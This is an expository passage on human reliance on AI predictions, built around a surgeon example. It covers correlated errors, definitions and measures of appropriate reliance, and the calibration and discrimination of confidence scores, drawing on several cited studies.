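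Shared errors also make averaging less useful when the two estimates are equally accurate. If each estimate has a spread of 10 minutes, their average has a spread of 7.1 minutes when the errors are uncorrelated, 8.7 when the correlation is 0.5, and 9.7 when it is 0.9. Averaging works because the error in one estimate partly cancels the error in the other, which can't happen when both contain the same error.

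A surgeon who doesn't realize that the model has used her clue would still give its prediction a weight of 0.8. Her error would then have a spread of 5.3 minutes, slightly worse than the model's 5, but she would believe it was 4.5. Psychologists call this mistake correlation neglect. The harm is small in this example, but Amin and colleagues show that the mistake can leave a person worse off than having no model. If a surgeon has ten clues and treats the prediction of a model that averages only two of them as new evidence, she gives those two too much weight, and the variance of her error rises by about 11%.

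In this framework, a person who neglects correlation still gains from any informative model if she has fewer than half of the model's clues. If she has more than half, a weak model harms her and only a stronger one helps. This is a mathematical result about one kind of mistake. The evidence that people make this mistake comes from earlier experiments, including one with radiologists.

Recent measurements suggest that people and models share some errors, but fewer than models share with one another. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with committees of three people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe actions. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and one of the models 65.3%. The correlation between a committee's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two models from different companies.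 *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four AI models on detecting synthetic images among possible legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between a person being right and a model being right ranged from 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for pairs of models. These figures suggest agreement from a second model would usually reassure the surgeon less than agreement from a person of similar accuracy.

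The simple odds rule can be well off when the surgeon and the model tend to make the same errors. Suppose that on patients like this one the surgeon is right 70% of the time and the model 80%, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.41. When they disagree, the model is right about 72% of the time, not the 63% the rule gives. When they agree, they are right about 82% of the time, not 90%. The surgeon therefore has more reason than the rule implies to follow whichever of them is more accurate when they disagree, and less reason to feel reassured when they agree.

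### Broken legs

The surgeon's strongest reason to depart from a good model is having information the model was not given. In the classic example, from Meehl's 1954 book, an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The equation has no variable for broken legs, so anyone who knows about the accident should ignore its prediction.

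The odds rule shows how strong such a fact must be to overturn the prediction. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the fact must be more than nine times as common among similar people who stay home as among those who go out. A freshly broken leg easily passes this test. If the professor merely looks tired, and tiredness is twice as common among those who stay home, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, which is still an 82% chance that he goes out.

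The fact must also be new to the model. If the surgeon adds 20 minutes because the patient is obese, and the scheduling model has already accounted for obesity, she counts it twice. She doesn't necessarily need an explanation of each prediction to avoid this, since a list of the model's inputs would show whether it received the fact. The list wouldn't show how much the fact changed the prediction, or whether the model had picked it up indirectly from another input.

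Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. This can happen even to someone who is good at spotting exceptions. Suppose a model is right about 90 patients in 100. A surgeon who overrides 8 of its 10 errors, but also 10 of its 90 correct predictions, lowers accuracy from 90% to 88%. A better model leaves fewer errors to catch, so she has to be more selective to improve on it.

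The objection concerns how people use private information and doesn't imply that they have none. A surgeon who overrode the model only for rare, well-established facts with a large effect might do better than the model. The presence of a quick assistant probably doesn't qualify unless the surgeon knows roughly how many minutes he saves. If she does, she can subtract them from the prediction and make no other change.

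### What a rational agent would gain

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calculates the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case between a person's answer and a model's prediction. It uses a hypothetical rational agent who sees the details of each case and both answers, knows how often each is right in every kind of case, and picks the one with the better expected payoff. The maximum gain is the difference between this agent's expected payoff and the payoff from either always following the person or always following the model, whichever is better.

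The gap can be zero even when the model makes many mistakes. If the surgeon has a 70% chance of being right about every patient and the model an 80% chance, the best blanket policy is to follow the model, and the rational agent always does the same. If the model is instead right 95% of the time for half of the patients and 65% for the others, the agent follows the surgeon on the harder half and is right 82.5% of the time, 2.5 percentage points more than under the blanket policy. But if the surgeon also finds those patients harder and is right about only 55% of them, the agent should follow the model for every patient. The gain then disappears, and even a correctness assessment that identified the harder half perfectly wouldn't help the surgeon choose an answer.

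Guo and colleagues also divide the gap between the rational agent and a real person into two losses. One comes from following the model too often or too rarely. To measure it, they imagine an agent who must follow the model exactly as often as the person did but chooses the best cases for doing so. The remaining loss comes from following the model in the wrong cases.

They reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the model was so much better than they were that the rational agent gained little from seeing their answers. An experiment like that can hardly show a person and a model doing better together than either alone. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school entrance test. Those assisted by a model did better than either people or the model alone, but still fell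 well short of the rational agent. They followed the model too often, but this explained little of the shortfall, which came mostly from following it on the wrong questions.

In the remaining experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. They did better when they gave probabilities than when they answered yes or no, and their yes-or-no answers didn't follow consistently from their probabilities. The cost rule requires a consistent threshold, so a person may fail to apply it even when her probabilities are reasonable.

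The benchmark is hard to estimate because almost every case in these experiments was unique. The researchers' main calculation treated the collected data as the whole truth, which overestimates how well the rational agent would do. They checked their conclusions by grouping similar cases, which gives a lower estimate. The benchmark is useful for measuring decisions, but a surgeon couldn't follow it as a procedure because she doesn't know how often she and the model are right in each kind of case.

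The same approach can value any extra piece of information, which is the aim of the 2025 paper with the umbrella example. A signal's value is how much it raises the rational agent's expected payoff when the agent already has the person's decisions, so it depends on what the person already knows. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease affecting one person in a thousand. A doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One positive result means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but two independent ones mean 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, the two sources are very useful, but only when combined.

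Two equally accurate models can also differ in how much they add to people's own judgment. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices before and after seeing a model's prediction. One model used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them, while the other used only the four features that people could understand. Both models were off by about 14% on average. For a rational agent who already had people's estimates, the model with the disguised features would have cut the error by 4.6 percentage points and the other by 2.0. The participants reduced their own errors by 6.2 points with the first model and 6.0 with the second. (These reductions are larger because they start from people's raw guesses, whereas the agent had already made the best use of those guesses.) The first model helped participants more, as expected, but only slightly,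 and the researchers had designed it to have an advantage.

People may fail to use much of the information available to them. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on detecting deepfake videos, they found that a model's predictions contained about 65% of the total available information value, and people's unaided decisions about 15%. People's decisions after seeing the predictions contained only about 30%, so they would have done better to adopt the predictions outright.

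The rational agent has no use for most explanations of individual predictions. Guo and colleagues note that an explanation repackages the details of the case and the prediction, which the agent already has, so it can't change the agent's choice. A real surgeon knows less than this agent, so an explanation may still help her use the information already available.

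## What counts as appropriate reliance

Suppose a model predicts that a patient won't need an intensive-care bed, and predictions like this one are right 90% of the time. The surgeon rejects the prediction and reserves a bed, and the patient turns out to need it. Assume that reserving an unneeded bed would have been as bad as failing to reserve a needed one. Researchers widely agree that people should rely on models appropriately, giving predictions the weight they deserve. But they define appropriate reliance differently, and some definitions would approve of the surgeon's decision while others wouldn't.

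By the most common definition, a person relies appropriately when she follows a prediction that turns out to be right or rejects one that turns out to be wrong. Following a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. The surgeon rejected a wrong prediction, so by this definition she relied on the model appropriately.

Fok and Weld (2023) call this "outcome-graded" reliance in *In Search of Verifiability*. They prefer a "strategy-graded" definition, under which a person relies on the model appropriately if she follows it when she can expect it to do better than she would, and rejects its prediction otherwise. The surgeon contradicted a prediction that had a 90% chance of being right, so her own answer had a 10% chance. By this definition, she made a bad decision that turned out right by luck.

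In an older account, Lee and See (2004) argued that trust in automation should match what the system can do. People over-trust a system when their trust exceeds its capability and distrust it when their trust falls short. This doesn't settle the surgeon's case, since she may correctly believe that such predictions are right 90% of the time and still reject this one. Matching trust to capability would be enough if the model's errors followed no detectable pattern. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that a person should then always follow the model if it is better than she is on average, and never follow it if it is worse. If the errors do follow a detectable pattern, she can do better by judging each case, but knowing how accurate the model is overall isn't enough to identify which predictions to reject.

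### Judging the decision or the result

Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply the outcome definition until the result is known, so it can't guide the surgeon while she is deciding. Identical decisions can also be classified differently under it. Two loan applicants might have the same details and get the same prediction from a model. If one repays and the other defaults, a loan officer who followed both predictions relied appropriately once and over-relied once, although she couldn't tell the applicants apart. Fok and Weld also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time, working with a model that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the model on a rare occasion when it is wrong, her sensible decision counts as a failure under the outcome definition.

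The best defence of the outcome definition is that results are also evidence of what a person knew. Suppose half of the surgeon's rejections come from private information and are right 80% of the time, while the other half are hunches and are right 10% of the time. When a rejection proves right, there is an 89% chance that she had private information. A researcher can score outcomes without guessing her reasons, and luck matters less over many cases. If she regularly rejected predictions that had a 90% chance of being correct on a hunch, about nine in ten of those rejections would prove wrong.

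Fok and Weld acknowledge that the strategy definition leaves open what information the person should use to form her expectation. If she uses only the past performance of the model and herself, she will always follow the same one and can never do better than both. She might also use the details of the case. For example, experienced photographers let a camera set the exposure automatically but override it for snowy landscapes, where they know it tends to go wrong. Or she might use the prediction itself, if she knows that the model is rarely wrong when it predicts yes and often wrong when it predicts no.

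Whether the surgeon was right to reject the prediction depends on this choice. If the 90% describes the model's record on similar patients, and she had noticed something as telling as Meehl's broken leg, the chance that the model was correct, given everything she knew, may have been far below 90%. In that case, rejecting the prediction was appropriate by both definitions. They conflict only if she had no such reason. The strategy definition seems the better standard for a single decision, provided it takes account of what the person knew. Outcomes over many cases are the best evidence of whether people meet that standard.

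A definition of appropriate reliance also has to account for how bad each kind of error is. Fok and Weld recommend relying on whichever party is more likely to be right. But if leaving a sick patient without a bed were 20 times as bad as reserving one unnecessarily, the surgeon would be right to reject the 90% prediction that the patient won't need one, even with no private information. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing expected payoffs. Their approach also distinguishes a rejection that was nearly as good as accepting from one that was clearly foolish, which a count of right and wrong outcomes can't do.

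### The two-part measure

People often agree with a prediction before they see it, so Schemmer and colleagues use the judge-advisor sequence and count only cases in which the first answer differs from the prediction. They calculate two scores:

relative AI reliance = switches to a right prediction / cases where only the model was right at first

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against a wrong prediction / cases where only the person was right at first

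Suppose the surgeon and the model each judge whether 100 patients need a bed. She then sees the predictions and gives her final answers.

| Who was right at first | Patients | Surgeon right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the model | 20 | 15 |
| Only the surgeon | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 |

On their own, the surgeon is right about 70 patients and the model about 80. She switches to the model's answer for 15 of the 20 patients that only the model got right, so her relative AI reliance is 0.75. She keeps her own answer for 4 of the 10 that only she got right, so her relative self-reliance is 0.40. She finishes with 79 right answers, nine more than she had alone but one fewer than she would get by always following the model. Perfect discernment would give her 90, because she and the model are both wrong about the other 10.

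Neither score means much alone, because always following the model gives scores of 1 and 0, and never following it gives 0 and 1. Switching at random gives scores that add up to about 1, however often the person switches. When the surgeon and the model disagree, she follows 75% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones, so her scores are 0.75 and 0.40, which add up to 1.15. She therefore has some ability to tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, but not much.

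If the agreements counted too, she would have followed 75 of the 80 right predictions (94%) and rejected only 4 of the 20 wrong ones (20%). The first figure overstates how well she recognizes good predictions, since she had already given 60 of those answers herself. The second attributes to the model's influence ten mistakes she had made before seeing its predictions. Schemmer and colleagues consider this distinction ethically important because leading a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis is worse than failing to correct a wrong one.

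Because the scores leave out agreements, neither measures the harm when a matching prediction makes the surgeon surer of a wrong answer. The scores also depend on few cases per person. Schemmer and colleagues showed each participant 16 hotel reviews, with eight right and eight wrong predictions. A participant who was right about half of the reviews unaided would have roughly four cases behind each score, so one different choice would change a score by about 0.25. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing groups than for judging one surgeon.

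Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the model together perform better than either does alone, though they allow that legal or ethical aims could call for a different standard. The surgeon fails this test with 79 right answers. If she had kept her answer in six of the ten cases instead of four, she would have had 81 and passed.

The test set by Schemmer and colleagues equates appropriate reliance with complementarity, which is sometimes impossible to achieve. In 2008 Wang and colleagues discussed a person who is right 50% of the time using automation that is right 99% of the time, and concluded that it would be appropriate for her always to rely on it. She would then match the automation but not beat it, so she would fail the test. If she can't tell which 1% of its outputs are wrong, she can't do better. Complementarity is a sensible aim for a hospital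 choosing a system, but a person can rely on a model as well as anyone could and still not achieve it.

### When overriding the model pays

By always following the model, the surgeon would get 80 answers right. Each time she overrides a wrong prediction she gains one, and each time she overrides a right one she loses one:

final right answers = model's right answers + correct overrides − wrong overrides

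She overrides the model nine times, correctly in four cases and wrongly in five, so she gets 80 + 4 − 5 = 79 right. When there are two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones.

The surgeon has to be more selective about overriding a more accurate model. A model that is right 80% of the time makes four right predictions for every wrong one, so her overrides fix more errors than they introduce only if she overrides wrong predictions at more than four times the rate at which she overrides right ones. She overrides 20% of the wrong predictions (4 of 20) and about 6% of the right ones (5 of 80), a ratio of 3.2, which is too low. The ratio would have to exceed 9 for a model that is right 90% of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time.

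If some mistakes do more harm than others, she has to consider the effects of her overrides as well as how many were correct. Suppose each of her four correct overrides found a bed for a patient who needed one, and each of her five wrong ones reserved a bed that stayed empty. She may have done more good than harm, even though she made one more mistake than the model.

In tasks with many possible answers, rejecting a wrong prediction doesn't guarantee a right answer. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake sorting images into 1,000 categories with a model that is right only 10% of the time. Both always recognize when the model is right, and otherwise they solve the problem themselves. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the model, Avery reaches 82% and Blake 55%. Both rely on the model almost perfectly by the outcome definition, but Avery's final answers are far better.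 A good reliance score therefore doesn't show that the final decisions are good, though this isn't a fault in a measure of reliance.

### How much people rely and how well they do it

The hospital can't tell from the surgeon's 79 correct answers how she used the predictions. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, separate the quantity of reliance from its quality. Quantity is the share of predictions that the final answers match. For the surgeon it is 91%, because she already agreed with 70 predictions and changed her answer to match another 21. Quality is how well she chose which predictions to follow, given how many she followed.

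To measure quality, Schoeffer and colleagues work out the best and worst results possible at that quantity. If all nine of her overrides had been correct, she would have been right 89 times, and if all nine had been wrong, 71 times. Her quality is her position between these limits:

(79 − 71) / (89 − 71) = 0.44

If a person overrides no more often than the model errs, this equals the share of her overrides that are correct, here four out of nine. In that case, overriding improves accuracy when quality is above 0.5. Someone who overrode nine predictions at random would have an average quality of 0.2, because only 20% of the predictions are wrong. The surgeon is therefore much better than chance at choosing what to override, but not good enough to improve on the model.

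Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using quality to compare studies of different models. These comparisons need care because the score for random overriding depends on the model's accuracy. If the model were right 95% of the time, occasional random overrides would have an average quality of 0.05, and a score of 0.44 would be a much greater achievement.

How often someone relies on a model limits what good judgement can achieve. A model that is correct for 80 of 100 patients makes only 20 errors, so a surgeon who overrides it more than 40 times must make more wrong overrides than correct ones. She can't beat the model, however well she chooses which predictions to override. With a model that is correct for 90 patients, the limit falls to 20 overrides.

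Schoeffer and colleagues also show why you can't tell from accuracy alone how an explanation, or any other aid, has changed people's behaviour. In their example, the model is right about 70 of 100 cases, and a person who can't tell its right predictions from its wrong ones follows half of them, so she is right 50 times. With one aid, she follows only 30 predictions, all of them right, and overrides the model's 30 errors and its other 40 right predictions. With another, she follows 90 predictions and overrides ten right ones. Both aids raise her accuracy to 60%, but the first makes the quality of her reliance perfect and the second reduces it to zero.

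In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the share of trials classed as appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when participants saw more detailed advice with explanations. Participants followed the model more often but did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. The model was right on 75% of trials, so someone who always followed it would have scored 75%.

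The definition can even determine whether a person over-relies or under-relies. Schoeffer and colleagues call it over-reliance when people follow more predictions than the model gets right. The surgeon follows 91 predictions and the model gets 80 right, so she over-relies. Guo and colleagues look only at disagreements and compare how often she follows the model with how often their rational agent would. She follows it in 21 of 30 disagreements. If nothing distinguished one disagreement from another, the agent would follow the model in all 30, because the model is right in 20 of them, so she under-relies. If the agent could recognize every model error, it would follow the model in only those 20, so she slightly over-relies.

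Guo and colleagues noticed this kind of contradiction in published experiments. People using a model often did better than people alone but worse than the model, which suggests they should have followed it more. But when researchers counted mistakes by outcome, most came from accepting wrong predictions. A hospital that saw only the second finding might warn its surgeons to be more sceptical. Unless the warning also made them better at spotting errors, they would probably reject more right predictions than wrong ones, and their decisions would get worse.

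### What studies measure

Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten judged each final answer by whether it followed a right prediction or rejected a wrong one, and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used Cabitza and colleagues' 2023 approach, which also covers agreements and assesses whether the model's influence helped or harmed the decision. The three approaches also use different terms for switching from a wrong initial answer to a right prediction: "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance", respectively.

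Sixteen of the experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, the most common measure. Thirteen measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance, which could make following the model too much look like a bigger problem than following it too little. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Eight reported how often people switched to the model's answer, which doesn't show whether they should have. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) draws the same distinction and notes that some researchers only check whether people do better with the model than alone. The surgeon would pass that check, with 79 right answers using the model and 70 alone, although the hospital would get slightly better results from the model without her.

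Two studies can also calculate "over-reliance" differently. Raees and Papangelis define it as the number of times people changed a right first answer to a wrong one, divided by all initial disagreements. For the surgeon this is 6 out of 30, or 20%. Dividing by the cases where only she was right gives 6 out of 10, or 60%. Counting every wrong prediction that her final answer matched gives 16 out of 20, or 80%. A reported rate of over-reliance means little unless the study reports which cases it counted.

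Raees and Papangelis excluded experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so all 22 made some attempt to measure whether reliance was appropriate. The rest of the field may measure reliance less carefully. They also note that researchers have developed these measures mostly for tasks with a fixed right answer. It's harder to say what counts as over-reliance when a language model drafts a letter that is partly good and partly bad.

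Twenty of the 22 experiments also asked participants for their opinions, such as how much they trusted the system or how confident they felt. Those ratings can't replace a record of what people did, because a single rating describes the whole system, while appropriate reliance depends on which predictions a person follows. Suppose two surgeons see the same 100 cases, give the model the same trust rating and follow it in 20 of their 30 disagreements with it. One follows it in the 20 where it is right and finishes with 90 right answers. The other follows all ten of its wrong predictions and only ten of its right ones, so she finishes with 70, no better than she would have done without the model.

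Trust ratings can also stay the same when behaviour changes. Schemmer and colleagues found that average trust was almost the same in groups with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale), while relative AI reliance was 39% with explanations and 30% without, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. A questionnaire may still help explain why someone rejected a prediction, or suggest whether she will keep using the system. But a researcher has to compare her decisions with the correct answers to find out whether the predictions she rejects are correct or incorrect.

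## Confidence scores as assessments of correctness

Showing the surgeon a number is the most direct way to tell her how likely a prediction is to be right. Her screen might read "no intensive-care bed needed, 85%". An explanation would give her reasons and leave her to work out the likelihood from them.

A confidence score has two practical advantages over a list of reasons. The hospital can check it by collecting the predictions that scored about 85% and counting how many were right, whereas nobody has an equally simple test for reasons. The surgeon can also use it directly when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A score of 85% for "no bed" means a 15% chance that the patient needs one, and she can compare that with the threshold at which reserving a bed becomes worthwhile.

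The disadvantage is that she can't see what went into the number, such as whether the model took the patient's earlier operation into account. For a quantity such as the length of an operation, a range can serve the same purpose as a score. For example, a model might predict 140 minutes, with an 80% chance that the operation will take between 115 and 170. But most experiments on confidence have used choices between fixed answers.

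### Calibration and discrimination

If a model is right 80% of the time and shows "80%" beside every patient's prediction, its confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone choose which predictions to reject. For that, the scores have to be higher on right predictions than on wrong ones, a property called discrimination.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) treats the two as separate dimensions. It measures calibration with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into groups with similar scores and compares each group's average score with its success rate:

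calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group × gap between average score and success rate)

A common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than random.

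Suppose a model makes 200 predictions and gets 160 right. On 100 easy cases it is right 95 times, and on 100 hard ones 65 times. The hospital could attach scores to these predictions in three ways:

| Score on easy cases | Score on hard cases | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 65% | 0 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 90% | 14.5 points | 0.73 |

The scores in the last row are far too high, but they separate right predictions from wrong ones exactly as well as those in the row above. A surgeon who took the scores literally would follow the model too often on hard cases. If she had kept records, she could learn that the model is right about 65% of the time when it reports 90%. Records would not help her with the constant 80% score, because it doesn't distinguish hard cases from easy ones. She could still compare it with her own confidence in each case, but only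 her confidence would vary.

Even with an AUROC of 0.73, the scores don't fully separate the model's errors from its correct predictions. Five of its 40 errors are among the easy cases, and most of its predictions on the hard cases are right. If she rejected every prediction that scored 65%, she would reject 65 right ones along with 35 wrong ones, so she would do better only if her own answers on those cases were right more than 65% of the time.

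### Where the scores come from

A classifier, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, usually computes a number for each answer and rescales the numbers to add up to 1. Developers commonly use the largest as the confidence score. This score looks like a probability, but it isn't guaranteed to match how often the model is correct.

Developers can correct the scores with past predictions whose outcomes they know. One method sorts these predictions by score, cuts them into groups of equal size and replaces each score with the success rate of its group. This would turn the 99% and 90% in the table into 95% and 65%. Another method divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant before the rescaling, which makes all the scores less extreme if the constant is above 1. Corrections like these can't separate right predictions from wrong ones that started with the same score.

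A correction also holds only for patients like those in the records. If a hospital that has treated only adults starts to admit children, a prediction for a child may still score 95%, even though the records contain no children to check that score against. Some systems therefore measure how far a new case lies from the training data and flag it if the distance is too great. A flagged prediction may still be right, but the surgeon has less reason to believe its score. The system can also miss an unusual patient whose recorded inputs are ordinary, just as the inputs to Meehl's equation would have been ordinary for the professor with the broken leg.

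Language models need other methods because they write their answers in words. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can use the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did with two models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For short written answers, they had a model answer the question, then gave it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the score.

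Someone without access to these probabilities can ask the model how confident it is, but Steyvers and colleagues note that earlier work found stated confidence less accurate than probabilities taken from the model. Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. If nine answers out of ten name the same drug, the score is 90%. This takes ten times as much computing as asking once, and it can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

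A probe uses the model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Developers record these states for many answers marked right or wrong, then train a small classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier's output on a new answer is the confidence score. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier evidence that internal states can be used to distinguish true statements from false ones. A probe requires access to the model's internal states and enough marked answers, and it may work less well on questions unlike those in its training data.

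### How reliable the scores are

Research on language models has reported good calibration more often than good discrimination, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). In the published results the paper reviewed, most AUROC values for separating right answers from wrong ones fell between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, across methods and models. The AUROC of 0.73 in the table above is therefore not unusually low.

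In the paper's example, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least confident answers would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. Out of 100 answers, 75 of them correct, fewer than 40 would remain. A surgeon could rely heavily on those answers, but she would have to decide without the model's help in more than 60 cases, including at least 38 that the model had got right.

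These figures are for factual questions, and a model that classifies X-rays may do better or worse. They also come from studies published over several years, so the newest models may perform better. Still, the range covers several methods, which suggests that a hospital can't expect to solve the problem by switching between them.

Putting a score into words can make it less reliable. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models order expressions such as "unlikely" and "almost certain" much as people do, but attach distorted probabilities to them. Using larger models or asking for an explanation did not reliably correct this. A model's consistency in using the words was also only loosely related to its accuracy, so a user who sees that a model uses "likely" consistently learns little about how often its "likely" answers are right.

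*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models that explain risks to people. It found that giving a language model sound statistics doesn't solve the problem, because errors arise when the model turns the statistics into words. A hospital could therefore calculate a good score for the surgeon and still mislead her by having a language model phrase it. Showing her the number as well would be an easy precaution.

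### When calibrated scores mislead

Even if the hospital's score is perfectly calibrated and the surgeon's own confidence is calibrated too, she might be unable to make good decisions by combining them in any sensible way. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

In the proof, a rational person is one who never becomes less willing to act when her own confidence or the model's score goes up. If she would reserve a bed when her confidence that it will be needed and the model's score are both 70%, she would also reserve it when both are 80%. This requirement can rule out the best decisions, even though it seems very mild.

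In a hypothetical group of 300 patients, the surgeon judges each patient by how frail they look and puts the chance that they need a bed at either 30% or 70%. The model relies mainly on blood tests and puts the chance at 5%, 50% or 95%.

| Model's score | Surgeon's estimate | Patients | Patients who need a bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 100 | 5 |
| 50% | 30% | 50 | 40 |
| 50% | 70% | 50 | 10 |
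| 95% | 70% | 100 | 95 |

The model's scores and the surgeon's estimates are both right on average. Half of the patients with a score of 50% need a bed. Of the 150 patients the surgeon puts at 30%, 45 need one, and of the 150 she puts at 70%, 105 do. But among the patients with a score of 50%, those she worries about need a bed much less often than those she doesn't. This could happen if the model gives 50% to patients with a particular abnormal result, which is harmless in most frail patients but a bad sign in people who look well.

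The surgeon would probably take a score of 50% to mean that the model's output favors neither choice, and so follow her own judgment. She would be right about only 20 of those 100 patients. If she reserved a bed for all of them, or for none, she would be right about 50. To be right about 80, she would have to reserve beds for the patients she thinks don't need one and refuse them to those she thinks do. If reserving an unneeded bed is as bad as failing to reserve a needed one, a rational person, as the proof defines the term, gets at most 240 of the 300 decisions right, although 270 are possible.

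Someone who had seen the table could easily make the better decisions. The difficulty is discovering what the table shows, because the surgeon sees only two numbers for each patient and has no reason to suspect that, for some patients, a higher estimate of her own means a lower risk. The theorem by Peng and colleagues, discussed earlier, likewise shows that separate track records aren't enough. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez add a condition under which the problem disappears.

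They call the condition alignment. A score is aligned with a person's confidence if the true chance never falls when her confidence and the score both rise or stay the same. Between the second and third rows of the table, the score stays at 50% and the surgeon's estimate rises, but the true chance falls from 80% to 20%. Misalignment is the size of the largest such reversal, here 60 percentage points. If there are no reversals, some rational way of combining the score and the person's confidence gives the best possible decisions, and if the reversals are small, the decisions can be nearly as good.

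A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily help. The theorem still applies when the score is exactly the true probability given the model's inputs, because the surgeon's confidence also depends on information outside those inputs. The proof shows only that such situations exist, not how common they are.

The remedy is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of the person's own confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The surgeon would first enter her own estimate. In cases where the system now shows 50%, it would show 80% if she had entered 30%, and 20% if she had entered 70%. She could then reserve a bed whenever the score was above 50% and get all 270 decisions right.

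This changes her role, because the new score already includes her opinion and she would count that opinion twice if she moved the score back towards her own estimate. The hospital would also need enough past cases at every level of her confidence. The scores would become inaccurate if her judgement improved or if she began adjusting her estimates to anticipate the system's response.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in an existing set of 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks. Alignment was best when participants had to recognise cities from photographs, the only task on which people who saw the model's scores did better than the model alone. It was worst when they had to say whether someone earned more than $50,000, where the largest reversal was about 30 points.

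The comparison gives the theory only weak support. On a task about dating paintings, the largest reversal was only about 6 points, but assisted participants fell well short of the model. Their AUROC, which measures how well answers separate the two possible outcomes, was 0.82, against the model's 0.87. On the income task, which had the worst alignment, assisted participants almost matched the model. Misalignment can't be the only reason people fail to benefit from scores, and the four tasks differed in many other ways.

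In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea more directly with a card game and 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a calibrated score for red and could change their guess. The researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards to show. In the group with the worst alignment, they showed fewer red cards when the pile held more than the score implied, and more red cards when it held fewer.

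When participants' first guess wasn't the better bet, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the better bet at least 15 percentage points more often. But these groups also saw more representative or more helpful cards. The researchers allowed for this by separating rounds with a good first guess from those with a bad one, though that may not remove every difference between the groups.

Another comparison avoids the problem. One group saw the same kind of misleading cards as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the scores to account for people's own confidence. The largest reversal fell from 20 points to 12, but participants ended on the better bet only about 2 percentage points more often. This gain was uncertain for those who had started with the worse bet. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from finer recalibration with more data. For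 now, the experiment suggests that alignment matters, but that improving it through recalibration may help decisions only a little.

### Following the numbers without deciding better

People respond to confidence scores. In an early test reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 participants to predict whether people in census records earned more than $50,000. Some participants were told how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. They switched to the model's answer much more often when this score was above 80%, while participants who weren't shown the score switched about equally often whatever the model's confidence. Those shown the score also relied on the model more at high confidence in a version that hid its answer and asked them only whether to let it decide.

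Their final decisions were no more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%. The model was more accurate at every level of confidence, so participants would have done better on average to always follow it. When the model had low confidence, the case was usually hard for them as well, as in the earlier example where the surgeon and the model struggle with the same patients. When it had high confidence, participants already agreed with it in most cases, so following it more closely changed few answers.

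Zhang and colleagues tested only nine people in each version of the experiment, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement, though the design also allowed little improvement.

A newer experiment shows how much can depend on whether a model is confident in the cases it gets right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After a first attempt, participants saw a recommendation and a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident in it. The researchers had scripted the recommendations so that half were right, whereas people working alone in a pilot had solved about 26% of the puzzles.

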